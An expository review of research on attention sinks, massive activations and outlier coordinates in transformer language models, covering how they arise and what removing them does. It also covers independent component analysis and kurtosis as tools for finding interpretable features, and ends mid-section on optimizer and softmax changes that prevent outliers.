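The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. The network can also recognize it easily because the first token can attend only to itself. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that this makes its attention output longer. Other tokens average many value vectors, which cancels the parts in which the vectors differ. If all value vectors have length one and the same cosine similarity α with a common axis, the expected squared length of the attention output is α² + (1 − α²)Σ*pᵢ*², where the *pᵢ* are the attention weights. The sum equals 1 at the first token and 1/64 when a token spreads its weight evenly over 64 others. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the token 64 places later.

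An early MLP then amplifies this small difference. In most current models, an MLP multiplies two linear projections of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input along a particular direction. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, one or two early layers produce nearly all of the massive activation this way. In the paper's seven models, over 98% of vocabulary items developed a massive activation when placed first in the input, but rarely elsewhere.

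Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's normalized input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894. On the first token of a random sequence, its value was about 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the MLP random heavy-tailed vectors, its output spiked if the largest entry was in coordinate 894 but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. They found a similar coordinate in five other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

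Mao and colleagues then overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token of ten ordinary sentences. When they set it to −7.5 or lower, the first token's share of attention in the next layer dropped from 89% to about 46%, and the massive activations disappeared. Much of the remaining 46% may arise because early tokens have few others to attend to. If every token in a ten-token sentence spread its attention evenly, the first token would still receive 29%. The share stayed near 89% for every value above −2.5, including zero. A low enough value can therefore switch the sink off, but the sink does not depend on the coordinate's usual high value.

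Normalization turns the massive activation into a nearly fixed key. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues measured averages of about 2,557 and −1,507 for the two largest values. These two values alone give the 4,096-coordinate residual stream vector a root-mean-square size of about 46. Dividing by 46 leaves roughly 55 and −32 in those two coordinates but shrinks a typical entry of 0.2 to 0.004, so almost no information about the token remains. The key is then close to a fixed combination of two columns of the key matrix, whatever the text. If both values grew by 5%, the normalized vector would barely change, because the root-mean-square size would also grow by 5%.

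A head can attend to this key by default when no other token is relevant. Sun and colleagues found that the scores of tokens with massive activations tend to be slightly positive, while many other tokens' scores are negative. If the sink scores 1 and each of 100 other tokens scores −5, the sink gets 80% of the weight. If one relevant token then scores 5, that token gets 98%. The sink's value vector is small and nearly the same for all texts, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds roughly a constant. Near the end of the network, a few layers cancel the massive activation by writing values of opposite sign to the same coordinates.

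The account describes the mechanism convincingly, but it does not explain how large the activations get. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained 7-billion-parameter models and measured the share of heads with a sink. When the training loss covered only positions after the first 1,024, that share fell from 46% to 13%, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. This suggests that sinks mainly help heads make predictions from nearby words. If massive activations existed only to create sinks, they should have shrunk too, but the largest activation rose from about 3,800 to about 38,000 in the same comparison.

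### Rescaling by an outlier coordinate

Outlier coordinates can rescale the other coordinates through normalization, although they are large on most tokens and so cannot mark a single token as a sink. In a vector with 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 30, the root-mean-square size is about 1.4, so normalization shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.73. If the outlier grows to 100, they shrink to 0.30. A layer can therefore turn all the other coordinates up or down for later layers by changing only the outlier.

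Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, call this outlier-driven rescaling. They call an outlier coordinate a residual sink because it acts in normalization much as an attention sink acts in softmax. Both inflate the denominator but contribute little to the output, the attention sink because its value vector is small and the outlier coordinate because its per-channel gain is small. In one of their models, most gains were close to 1, but the gain of outlier coordinate 304 fell as low as 0.004. A gain that small would reduce the normalized outlier in the example above from 30 to 0.12.

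They also prove a bound. Let *r* be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, λ the largest gain and ε the ratio of the outlier's gain to λ. After normalization and gains, the root-mean-square size of the vector is at most

λ √(1 − *r*² + ε²*r*²)

When ε is small, this upper bound falls towards zero as the outlier comes to dominate the vector. The size itself may not fall with the bound, but it equals the bound when all the other gains are the same.

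Rescaling does not by itself explain why the outlier lies on a native axis, because a large component in any direction would inflate the root-mean-square size just as much. The gains may be part of the reason, since a per-channel gain can turn down a native axis but no other direction. They cannot be the whole reason, because Elhage et al. and He et al. found outliers in models without such gains. In those models, the matrices that read the stream could have learned to filter out a large component in any direction.

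Large recent models show that the two kinds of sink can come apart. Qiu and colleagues looked at four:

- Qwen3-235B-A22B has attention sinks, massive activations and an outlier coordinate. On the first token, coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000, and coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens. Here a massive activation and an outlier coordinate share an axis, unlike in the two LLaMA2 models that Sun and colleagues examined.
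- DeepSeek-V3 also has all three.
- Qwen3-Next has gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Its attention sinks are weaker and no activation exceeds 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is larger than the rest on all tokens.
- GPT-OSS adds a learned entry to each softmax, so that weight can go to no real token. Attention sinks and massive activations are gone from the text, but outlier coordinates remain.

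If outlier coordinates existed only to support attention sinks, they should have disappeared from GPT-OSS. They remain, so something else must maintain them, and rescaling is a reasonable candidate. However, these are observations of finished models and do not test what the coordinates do.

Qiu and colleagues trained new models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each. The table gives each model's largest activation and final training loss. "Clip" means they capped every value in the stream at the number shown. A gated norm multiplies each coordinate after normalization by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The pre-norm scale is a learned multiplier for each coordinate before normalization.

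| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clip at 100 or at 10 | Training diverged | None |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, pre-norm scale | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, gated norm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Pointwise function in place of normalization | 73 | 2.216 |
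| The same, with gates in both places | 53 | 1.969 |

Clipping hurt most when the model had no other way to switch its attention heads off. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 made the result only 0.003 worse. The directions' role in attention therefore seems to matter much more for stable training than their role in rescaling. Clipping is also an imprecise test, since a hard cap usually blocks the gradient of any value above it, which could destabilize training by itself.

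The pre-norm scale gives better evidence of rescaling. In a model with this extra parameter, the scale of coordinate 1326 grew to 7.19, while its gain after normalization was only 0.06. The network learned to enlarge the coordinate just before the division and shrink it just afterwards. The only apparent effect is to change the size of all the other coordinates.

Qiu and colleagues also replaced the MLP's usual activation function with one that limits large outputs. The largest activation fell to 1,300 and the loss rose to 1.975. Once the model had both kinds of gate, the same replacement slightly lowered the loss, from 1.951 to 1.948. The replacement had apparently raised the loss by making outliers harder to produce, which no longer mattered once the gates did the outliers' job.

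The poor result without normalization, which seems to be the strongest evidence that rescaling is essential, may depend on the training recipe. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* used the same kind of pointwise function in a 7-billion-parameter model and got a perplexity of 10.0, against 10.1 with ordinary normalization. Its learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the models of Qiu and colleagues normally trained at 4.3 × 10⁻³. Their model without normalization or gates converged only at about a ninth of that rate. Rescaling may mainly make training at high learning rates possible. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why networks need it.

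### What trained models lose when the outliers go

Sun and colleagues trace removal experiments back to Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) and Zhao and colleagues (2023), who found outlier per-channel gains in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. Setting these gains to zero ruined the models. In LLaMA2-13B, the outlier gain is at coordinate 2100, which also has a massive activation.

Sun and colleagues then set the four massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect.

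Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts left perplexity unchanged at 5.47. The model depends on these values being present, but makes no measurable use of their small variations from text to text. They work like a constant that sits in the activations instead of the weights. This is strong evidence against reading them as features of the text.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated both interventions on a much wider range of models. The table shows some of their WikiText perplexities, measured with the usual beginning-of-text marker in place.

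| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

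Setting massive activations to their mean did little harm in almost every model, but setting them to zero did not always cause a collapse. GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 lost almost nothing when the activations were zeroed. Even models of the same family can differ sharply, as the two Gemma-2 models did. Owen and colleagues found only a weak tendency for the damage to be greater where massive activations appear and disappear abruptly, with a flat stretch in between. So the claim that massive activations are indispensable was first based on a model, LLaMA2, that is not typical of all transformers.

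The damage also depends on how one removes the sink. Peng and colleagues removed the beginning-of-text marker from the input to Mistral-7B-v0.3, the model that did so badly when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations. The share of heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention fell from 87% to 2%, and the loss on the remaining text fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change left the sink intact from the third layer on and raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.79.

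Two explanations could reconcile the Mistral results. The sink may have moved to a later position, since Sun and colleagues found that Mistral-7B also has massive activations at punctuation marks and at words such as "of", and Peng and colleagues counted only sinks at the first position. Or the damage from zeroing may come mostly from a mismatch with training. Without its massive activation, the first token shows its ordinary content after normalization, with a key and a value that the later layers never received from it in training. Heads that would have been idle may then write this content to the residual stream. Removing the marker creates no such mismatch, because the model then processes a text that starts with a different token.

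Smaller interventions can even improve performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better results on several tasks after making the hidden state of the massive-activation token less rigid, without changing the architecture or the training objective. Ordinary training therefore does not necessarily give these states the degree of rigidity that works best.

These experiments can show that a trained model depends on its outliers, but not that transformers in general need them. When Sun and colleagues gave each head of a GPT-2 model its own learned key and value, the model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also reports that gated attention removed sinks and massive activations with almost no increase in perplexity. The job itself still seems useful, because Peng and colleagues found two ways to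 make the sink form earlier in training, and both improved on the standard transformer by about as much as gated attention did.

### Outlier coordinates that carry information

The mean-replacement tests concern massive activations. Outlier coordinates take a value on every token, which gives them far more capacity to carry information, and several studies suggest that they do.

The most consistent finding links these directions to word frequency. *Outlier dimensions that disrupt transformers are driven by frequency* (Puccetti et al., 2022) reported that in BERT and a closely related model, the size of the outlier coordinates correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data. Qiu and colleagues note that this work also connects BERT's outliers with the attention that special tokens receive. Frequency and attention could therefore be parts of one mechanism, at least in those models.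 Macocco and colleagues traced last-layer outliers to the prediction of common words, and found that a model can override this default where it does not suit the context by putting opposing weight on the remaining coordinates.

Rudman and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned language models on classification tasks and found that a single outlier coordinate could be enough to predict the answer with a low error rate. This shows that the coordinate carries the answer after fine-tuning, but it may not have carried that information before, because fine-tuning can write a new result to any coordinate that already strongly influences the output.

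In a GPT-2-sized model trained with the public modded-nanogpt code, coordinate 275 of the 768 in the residual stream became an outlier within 600 training steps, with strongly negative values on nearly all tokens. The model's output matrix has no bias, and a vector that is zero in every other coordinate makes the model predict roughly the overall word frequencies in the training data, which is the best guess without any context. The coordinate thus works as a measure of uncertainty, since MLP neurons that respond to a specific fact can make it less negative and neurons that respond to ambiguous contexts can make it more negative.

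The full direction, the vector that best reproduces the word frequencies, has about half its magnitude in coordinate 275 and a quarter each in 360 and 573. Its prediction error is 7.73, compared with 7.66 for a perfect match and 10.8 for an even guess over all tokens. The coordinates differ slightly in content, with 360 favouring capitalized words that begin a document and 573 favouring pieces that continue a word.

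This example weakens one argument of Qiu and colleagues, who argue that the presence of residual sinks on all inputs suggests the sinks carry nothing specific to the text. A coordinate can be large on every token and still vary informatively around its average. The mean-replacement test could check for this in any outlier coordinate. Replacing the coordinate's values with their average should do no harm if it only rescales by a fixed amount, but should make predictions worse if it also tracks uncertainty or frequency.

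The growth of coordinate 275 started with a chance value. The token "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, and the most extreme entry of its random starting vector, about −3.7, was in coordinate 275. On the first step, training lowered the output weights on this coordinate for tokens that often follow "the", most of which are common, and raised them for most other tokens. On the second step, the MLP neurons learned to push the stream towards common tokens. This made the coordinate more negative on 98% of inputs, and the cycle repeated.

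The cycle explains how the coordinate came to represent word frequency, but it does not fully explain why the result lies so close to a few native axes. Coordinate 275 started at −3.7, which is about 14 when squared, while the squares of all 768 entries in the starting vector add up to roughly 768. It therefore held less than 2% of the vector's squared length. For that one entry to dominate, something has to treat the coordinates separately, as Adam does.

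## The case that they mark learned features

Coordinate 275 lies on a native axis and is strongly negative on nearly all tokens. Most features should have neither property, because little text is in Turkish or about video games, for example, and nothing in the architecture gives such features their own coordinates. Supporters of the feature view therefore measure kurtosis across tokens. They search every direction in activation space and expect the least Gaussian ones to represent what the model has learned. This claim is about what directions represent, so it is compatible with Adam being the reason some of them lie along an axis.

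### Why a feature should be less Gaussian than a mixture

A feature that is active on 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 95 if nothing interferes with it. A random direction contains a little of many features. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is close to Gaussian, so projections onto a random direction should be too. The least Gaussian directions should then be the ones that contain a single feature.

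Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give rules for kurtosis that make this exact in a simple case. Suppose there are *n* independent features, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ. A direction combines them with weights *z*₁, …, *zₙ*, whose squares add up to one so that the projection also has variance 1. Its excess kurtosis is then

κ(*z*₁⁴ + … + *zₙ*⁴)

With κ = 95, a direction that contains one feature scores 95, an equal mixture of two scores 47.5, and an equal mixture of 100 scores 0.95. Turning slightly away from a single-feature direction always lowers the score, so a search that keeps increasing the score ends at a feature.

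Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to transformers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues argue that interference from other active features should be roughly normally distributed, so a feature should stand out by its heavy tail.

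The argument assumes that the features are independent and that there are no more of them than coordinates. Transformers probably violate both assumptions, since topics and words occur together and superposition allows more features than coordinates. Hyvärinen and Oja note that the search still returns the least Gaussian directions in such cases, but these need not be the original features.

The converse of the argument doesn't hold either, since a massive activation that only marks the first token also produces a heavy tail.

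### How independent component analysis works

Independent component analysis (ICA) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The textbook example is separating two speakers' voices when two microphones each record a different mixture of them. FastICA, the version that Hyvärinen and Oja describe, works as follows on the activation vectors *x* of many tokens at one layer.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average vector from every *x*.
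2. Whiten the data. Write the covariance matrix as *EDEᵀ*, where the columns of *E* are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix *D* holds the variance along each. Then multiply every *x* by *ED*^(−1/2)*Eᵀ*. Every direction now has variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Choose a starting direction *w* of length one and project every token onto it, which gives the numbers *wᵀx*.
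4. Replace *w* by E[*x g*(*wᵀx*)] − E[*g*′(*wᵀx*)] *w* and rescale it to length one. Here *g* is the derivative of a contrast function *G*, which measures how far the projections are from Gaussian. A common choice for *G* is log-cosh, the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, and *g* is then the hyperbolic tangent.
5. Repeat step 4 until *w* stops turning. To find many directions at once, make them perpendicular to one another again after every update.

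If the data are Gaussian, the two terms in step 4 cancel for every *w*, because whitened Gaussian data have the same distribution in every direction. With other data, the update turns *w* towards a direction where the average of log-cosh differs as much as possible from its Gaussian value.

Whitening leaves only a rotation to find. For 768 coordinates, a rotation still has about 295,000 free parameters, half as many as an arbitrary matrix. The components come out in arbitrary order and with arbitrary signs.

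Centring and whitening also remove the large mean or variance that makes an outlier coordinate conspicuous. Centring reduces a coordinate that is 20 on every token to zero, and whitening gives one that varies widely the same variance as every other direction. Rotating the residual stream before the fit only rotates the components. ICA therefore can't show whether the native axes are special.

The choice of log-cosh matters because a single extreme point can greatly change kurtosis. If one token in a million lies 100 standard deviations out along some direction and the rest are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is about 100, slightly more than for a clean feature active on 10,000 of the million tokens. Log-cosh separates the two cases because it grows only linearly for large values. Its average is about 0.37 for a Gaussian. The single extreme token changes that by less than 1%, while the feature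 lowers it to about 0.10.

In *New Approximations of Differential Entropy for Independent Component Analysis and Projection Pursuit*, Hyvarinen adds that kurtosis is largely insensitive to structure near the centre of a distribution, even with unlimited data. In his tests, entropy approximations based on kurtosis did especially badly on sparse distributions, the kind that matter here.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that maximizes kurtosis directly. It uses only the model's weights, without running any text through the model. ROTATE multiplies the weight vector of an MLP neuron by the model's output matrix, which gives one number for each vocabulary item, and computes the kurtosis of those numbers. It then rotates the vector to raise this kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original neuron.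 To find further directions, it masks the vocabulary items with the most extreme values and starts again.

Avrahamy and colleagues also had to mask "glitch tokens", which are barely trained vocabulary items whose embeddings have extreme lengths. Without the mask, the search tended to settle on them. Hyvarinen warned about this weakness, and it shows that a search for high kurtosis can end at something the model has barely learned.

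Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether a description of each direction could predict which texts activate the neuron. With the mask in place, ROTATE scored between 0.46 and 0.71 in different layers of two models, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for SAE directions and at most 0.25 for the random baseline. FastICA, which they ran on the weights of one model, did no better than chance. Success with non-Gaussian directions therefore depends a good deal on the data and the details of the search.

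### Early results on word embeddings and transformers

The first convincing evidence for readable ICA components came from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, fitted ICA to 300-dimensional embeddings. One component was large for "cars", another was large for Italian words, and both were large for "ferrari".

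Readability was measured by adding an unrelated word to the five words with the highest values on a component, then scoring how clearly this intruder stood out. ICA scored 1.57, varimax rotation 1.26, and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks directions by variance, 1.13.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on independently trained embeddings for seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and used translations only afterwards to match the components. Many components matched across languages, including those for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. Components also matched between these embeddings and BERT, and between different image models. If a direction looked meaningful in English only by chance, we would not expect it to have a counterpart in Hindi.

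They also tested whether the matched components could pick out translations from English into five languages. On two sets of embeddings, ICA's top choice was correct 19% and 43% of the time, compared with about 1% and 2% for PCA. Randomly rotating and stretching each language's embeddings barely changed ICA's accuracy. On the first set, the accuracy of a method that learns a rotation from known translations fell from about 85% to 19%. The components must therefore come from the shape of the data rather than the axes used to store it. But these embeddings are mostly static word vectors, whereas a residual stream also carries context, position and a partly formed prediction.

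Cunningham and colleagues made an early comparison on transformers, using the residual streams of two Pythia models. GPT-4 described each direction based on text that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activations on other text. The direction's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Among SAE features, this score rose slightly with kurtosis. The paper gives the correlation as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in the table beside it, so kurtosis accounts for at most 6% of the variation in the scores. It still predicts the score better than variance, which had a correlation of 0.02.

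ICA was the best of the tested alternatives to SAEs, ahead of PCA, random directions and the native axes. The SAEs did far better in early layers, but their advantage declined with depth, and in layer 4 they were about level with ICA. The ICA baseline may have been weak because it used a standard FastICA program that has trouble with transformer activations. Lack of data is a less likely reason, since the program ran on about four million activation vectors, four times as many per layer as a more successful attempt three years later.

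### ICA Lens

That attempt, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), is the most thorough study of ICA on language models so far. Liu and Han wanted a way to look for features with little computation before training SAEs, which can require a great deal. Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, they fitted ICA to one million residual-stream vectors from a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text. They fitted ICA to the token embeddings separately.

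Their main change to FastICA was row normalization, which divides each token's vector by its length before centring. Without it, the first token in a model such as LLaMA2-7B can outweigh tens of thousands of ordinary tokens in the whitening step, because massive activations make its vector so long.

FastICA converged in 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers on raw activations and in 8 on normalized ones when every component had to settle. Liu and Han also used a looser test that accepted a layer if 95% of its components had settled, which raised these numbers to 6 and 10. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Normalization and the looser test together reduced the number of iterations by about a fifth.

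With 100,000 vectors, though, normalization made no difference to the number of layers where the fit converged. Convergence is also poor evidence of real structure, since fits to normalized activations converged in 9 layers with only 1,000 vectors, hardly more than the 768 components being estimated.

Liu and Han then compared the excess kurtosis of three kinds of direction across tokens. It was close to zero for random directions, clearly higher for the directions of public SAEs, and highest for ICA components. The order was the same in all three models. We can learn little from ICA's top rank, because the algorithm had searched similar text for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries and never measures kurtosis, yet still produces heavy-tailed directions.

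### What people saw in the components

Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 components from each model to test whether people could interpret them. Expert annotators read the text on which each component was strongest, proposed a label, and tried to find counterexamples by writing their own sentences. They labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low confidence, and could not explain the other 8.

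One high-confidence component comes from the first layer of GPT-2 Small and has the label "After". It has an excess kurtosis of 298. A noiseless feature of constant strength would need to be active on about one token in 300 to reach that value. The annotators tested the label on these sentences:

| Test sentence | Score at the word in italics | Rank among components |
|---|---|---|
| I went outside to play *after* I finished my homework. | −22.4 | 1 |
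| The puppy ran *after* the ball. | −22.7 | 1 |
| I went outside to play *when* I finished my homework. | −1.0 | 18 |
| The puppy ran *through* the ball. | +1.5 | 21 |

The minus sign is arbitrary because ICA determines a component only up to its sign. Of the two sentences with "after", one uses the word for time and the other for a chase, but their scores are nearly identical. The component seems to detect the word regardless of its meaning, so a second annotator changed the label to "after token".

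Other components respond to something broader. One in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, labeled "gaming language", scored 16.4 at the word "by" in a sentence about healers who get overwhelmed by damage. It scored −0.3 in a sentence of the same form about a manager whose team gets overwhelmed by work.

Components can also appear where they don't match a word's meaning. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that used "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. The last use referred to a bank of earth, but GPT-2 Small still represented it partly with financial components. At that point, the model had just read about counters and vaults and had not yet reached the word "earth".

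A second expert tested all 127 high-confidence labels on new sentences, and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6. This shows that the labels predict how the components behave on new text, which a list of top examples can't show. But the expert knew each label before testing it and chose sentences to suit it, so the result is weaker evidence than the same result from a blind test would be.

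### The heaviest tails need the least context

Annotators attributed 54 of the sampled components to single words, 33 to short phrases and 11 to spelling or form, such as words containing the letter Z. These narrow patterns are especially common among the most extreme components. To measure how much text a component depends on, Liu and Han took its strongest examples and removed everything before the target word. They then restored the preceding tokens one at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest, with the right sign. They call the average number of tokens, up to a limit of 11, the effective receptive field.

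Components with higher kurtosis needed less context in all three models, with Spearman rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The table gives some examples from the random sample, all with high-confidence labels.

| Model and layer | Label | Excess kurtosis | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | After | 298 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2 | Data | 234 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 25 | Citation marker | 94 | 7.5 |
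| Qwen 3.5 2B, 18 | Study protocol | 46 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | Gaming language | 31 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 24 | Immigration policy discussion | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9 | Polynomial or quadratic expression | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 8 | Time expression, then an event or change | 1.2 | 6.0 |

In the full sample, 19 components have an excess kurtosis above 100, and the annotators classed 16 of these as responding to a word. The 15 components they connected with a genre or a general topic all have values between 4 and 46. A researcher who starts with the heaviest tails will therefore mostly find detectors for particular tokens and phrases. More abstract features, if present, will tend to rank much lower, although the citation marker is an exception to this pattern.

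Components with very low kurtosis do seem harder to label confidently. Ten of the 150 components have an excess kurtosis below 2, and only one of those received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. However, the annotators were not blind to kurtosis, because their software displayed it next to the examples.

Liu and Han suggest that context explains the link Cunningham and colleagues found between kurtosis and interpretability scores. After seeing a few examples, people and language models can easily describe a direction that responds to one word. But if a direction responds to something said two sentences earlier, the usual short examples may leave out the cause. On this account, kurtosis partly measures how easy a feature is to describe, which isn't the same as how much it matters to the model.

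### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A direction with a convincing label may still be of little use, so Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, measures how much information about a text a few components carry. For a class such as world news, the benchmark picks the *k* components whose values differ most between articles inside and outside the class, and trains a linear classifier on those alone. Over eight datasets, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. Liu and Han had smaller SAEs to compare in only one Gemma layer, but those SAEs did worse than ICA, so ICA's good result isn't just an advantage of small dictionaries.

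The comparison with PCA is the most useful for the feature view because complete sets of ICA and PCA components describe the same space and differ essentially in rotation and scale. ICA's lead therefore suggests that non-Gaussian directions concentrate information about a text better than high-variance directions do. The benchmark results don't include a randomly rotated basis, which would have been another helpful comparison.

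The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the components most associated with a class to zero and checks whether this degrades the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the public SAEs when a small or moderate number of components were deleted. As the number grew, the SAEs matched and sometimes outperformed ICA, partly because deleting 500 components removes most of an ICA basis for GPT-2 Small but only a small part of an SAE dictionary. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings.

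If ICA and SAEs both find real features, their directions should sometimes coincide. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the most similar SAE direction in the same layer by cosine similarity. Most components had a moderately similar match. Among the sampled components of GPT-2 Small, the best match had a cosine similarity of 0.75, and the "After" component was typical at 0.44. The SAE feature that matched "After" was also the most active SAE feature on the same token.

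The weakest match in that sample, a component for the word "water", had a cosine of 0.10, and the SAE feature it was matched with was inactive on the component's strongest example. The closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16, so 0.44 is well above chance and 0.10 is no match. The annotators were confident about the "water" component, so a missing SAE counterpart doesn't prove that a component is meaningless.

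The partial overlap modestly supports the view that both methods pick up something real. But both look for sparse or heavy-tailed structure in activations from the same model, so the overlap could also come from shared mistakes.

### Controls that the evidence lacks

Liu and Han used random directions only in the kurtosis comparison and never showed them to the annotators. People are good at finding themes, so the annotators might have given some random directions plausible labels too. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much of the 85% rate of high-confidence labels is due to ICA. The matched-sentence tests help, because a vague theme would often fail them, but nobody ran them on random directions either.

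They did not study an untrained model. That control matters most for the heaviest tails, because even an untrained transformer gives each vocabulary item its own random vector, so a detector for "after" could exist before any learning. An untrained model seems much less likely to have a direction for gaming language that responds at the word "by".

Tokens at the start of a text could also have influenced the fits. According to the settings in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* (Liu and Han, 2026), the released Gemma version adds a beginning-of-text marker and samples from all tokens, which suggests that the fit included the positions where massive activations usually occur. Row normalization removes the length of these activations but keeps their unusual direction, so a direction that singles out first tokens would still have a very heavy tail. ICA would probably return it as a component, and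 an annotator could correctly label it "start of text" even though its main use is to let attention heads do nothing.

ROTATE comes closest to comparing a trained model with an untrained one. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the kurtosis of neuron weights across the vocabulary during the training of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. It rose sharply early on, mostly in the middle and final layers, and they conclude that it is a learned property. In two other models, they examined neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other. This is good evidence that training creates heavy tails in the weights and that these tails are connected with concepts. It doesn't settle the matter for activations, where a common word can produce a heavy tail simply by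 being a distinct token.

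## Which parts of training produce heavy-tailed coordinates

A sparse feature can explain a heavy tail across tokens, but not why a few native axes hold values in the hundreds or thousands. The comparisons with SGD pointed to Adam as the most likely cause, but they did not show whether it is the only one, or whether a model trained at normal speed can do as well without outliers. Researchers have since tested both points by training models from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They found that Adam is not the only cause, and that several recipes avoid outliers with almost no loss in performance.

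### Adam in rotated axes

Kaul and colleagues designed an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which scales updates as Adam does but along different axes. They draw a random orthogonal matrix *Q* for each block of weights before training and keep it fixed. Each step then goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient *g* as usual.
2. Rotate it, which gives *Qg*.
3. Update Adam's two running averages with the entries of *Qg* and their squares.
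4. Divide the first average by the root of the second, which gives a step *s* in the rotated axes.
5. Rotate the step back to *Qᵀs* and subtract it, times the learning rate, from the weights.

The model is unchanged, unlike those that Elhage and colleagues trained with built-in rotations. No weight has its own scale any more, because every entry of *Qg* mixes the gradients of many weights. Each block of weights has a different *Q*, so the layers no longer share optimizer axes, which large outliers seemed to require in the earlier experiments.

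A full *Q* for a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries. Kaul and colleagues report only 0.7 gigabytes of extra memory for a model with 130 million parameters, so their rotations must have a much simpler structure than a full *Q*. With such rotations, the optimizer's updates may still depend partly on the native axes.

### Softmax and the first token

The second change concerns attention. Ordinary softmax forces a head to spend all its attention somewhere, so Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator:

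softmax-1(*sᵢ*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / (1 + Σ exp(*sⱼ*))

The extra 1 works like a token that always scores zero and contributes nothing to the output. Suppose 100 tokens all score −8. Ordinary softmax still gives them 100% of the attention in total, while softmax-1 gives them about 3%, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

In a pair of GPT-2 models that differed only in their softmax function, the first token's share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%. Kaul and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary softmax in which every token could see the first ten tokens. One of the ten still dominated attention, but it was not always the first. This supports the idea that the first token usually becomes the sink because it is the only one every token can see.

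They then trained models with each change alone and with both together. All the models in the table use a normalization with a single gain and have no MLP biases.

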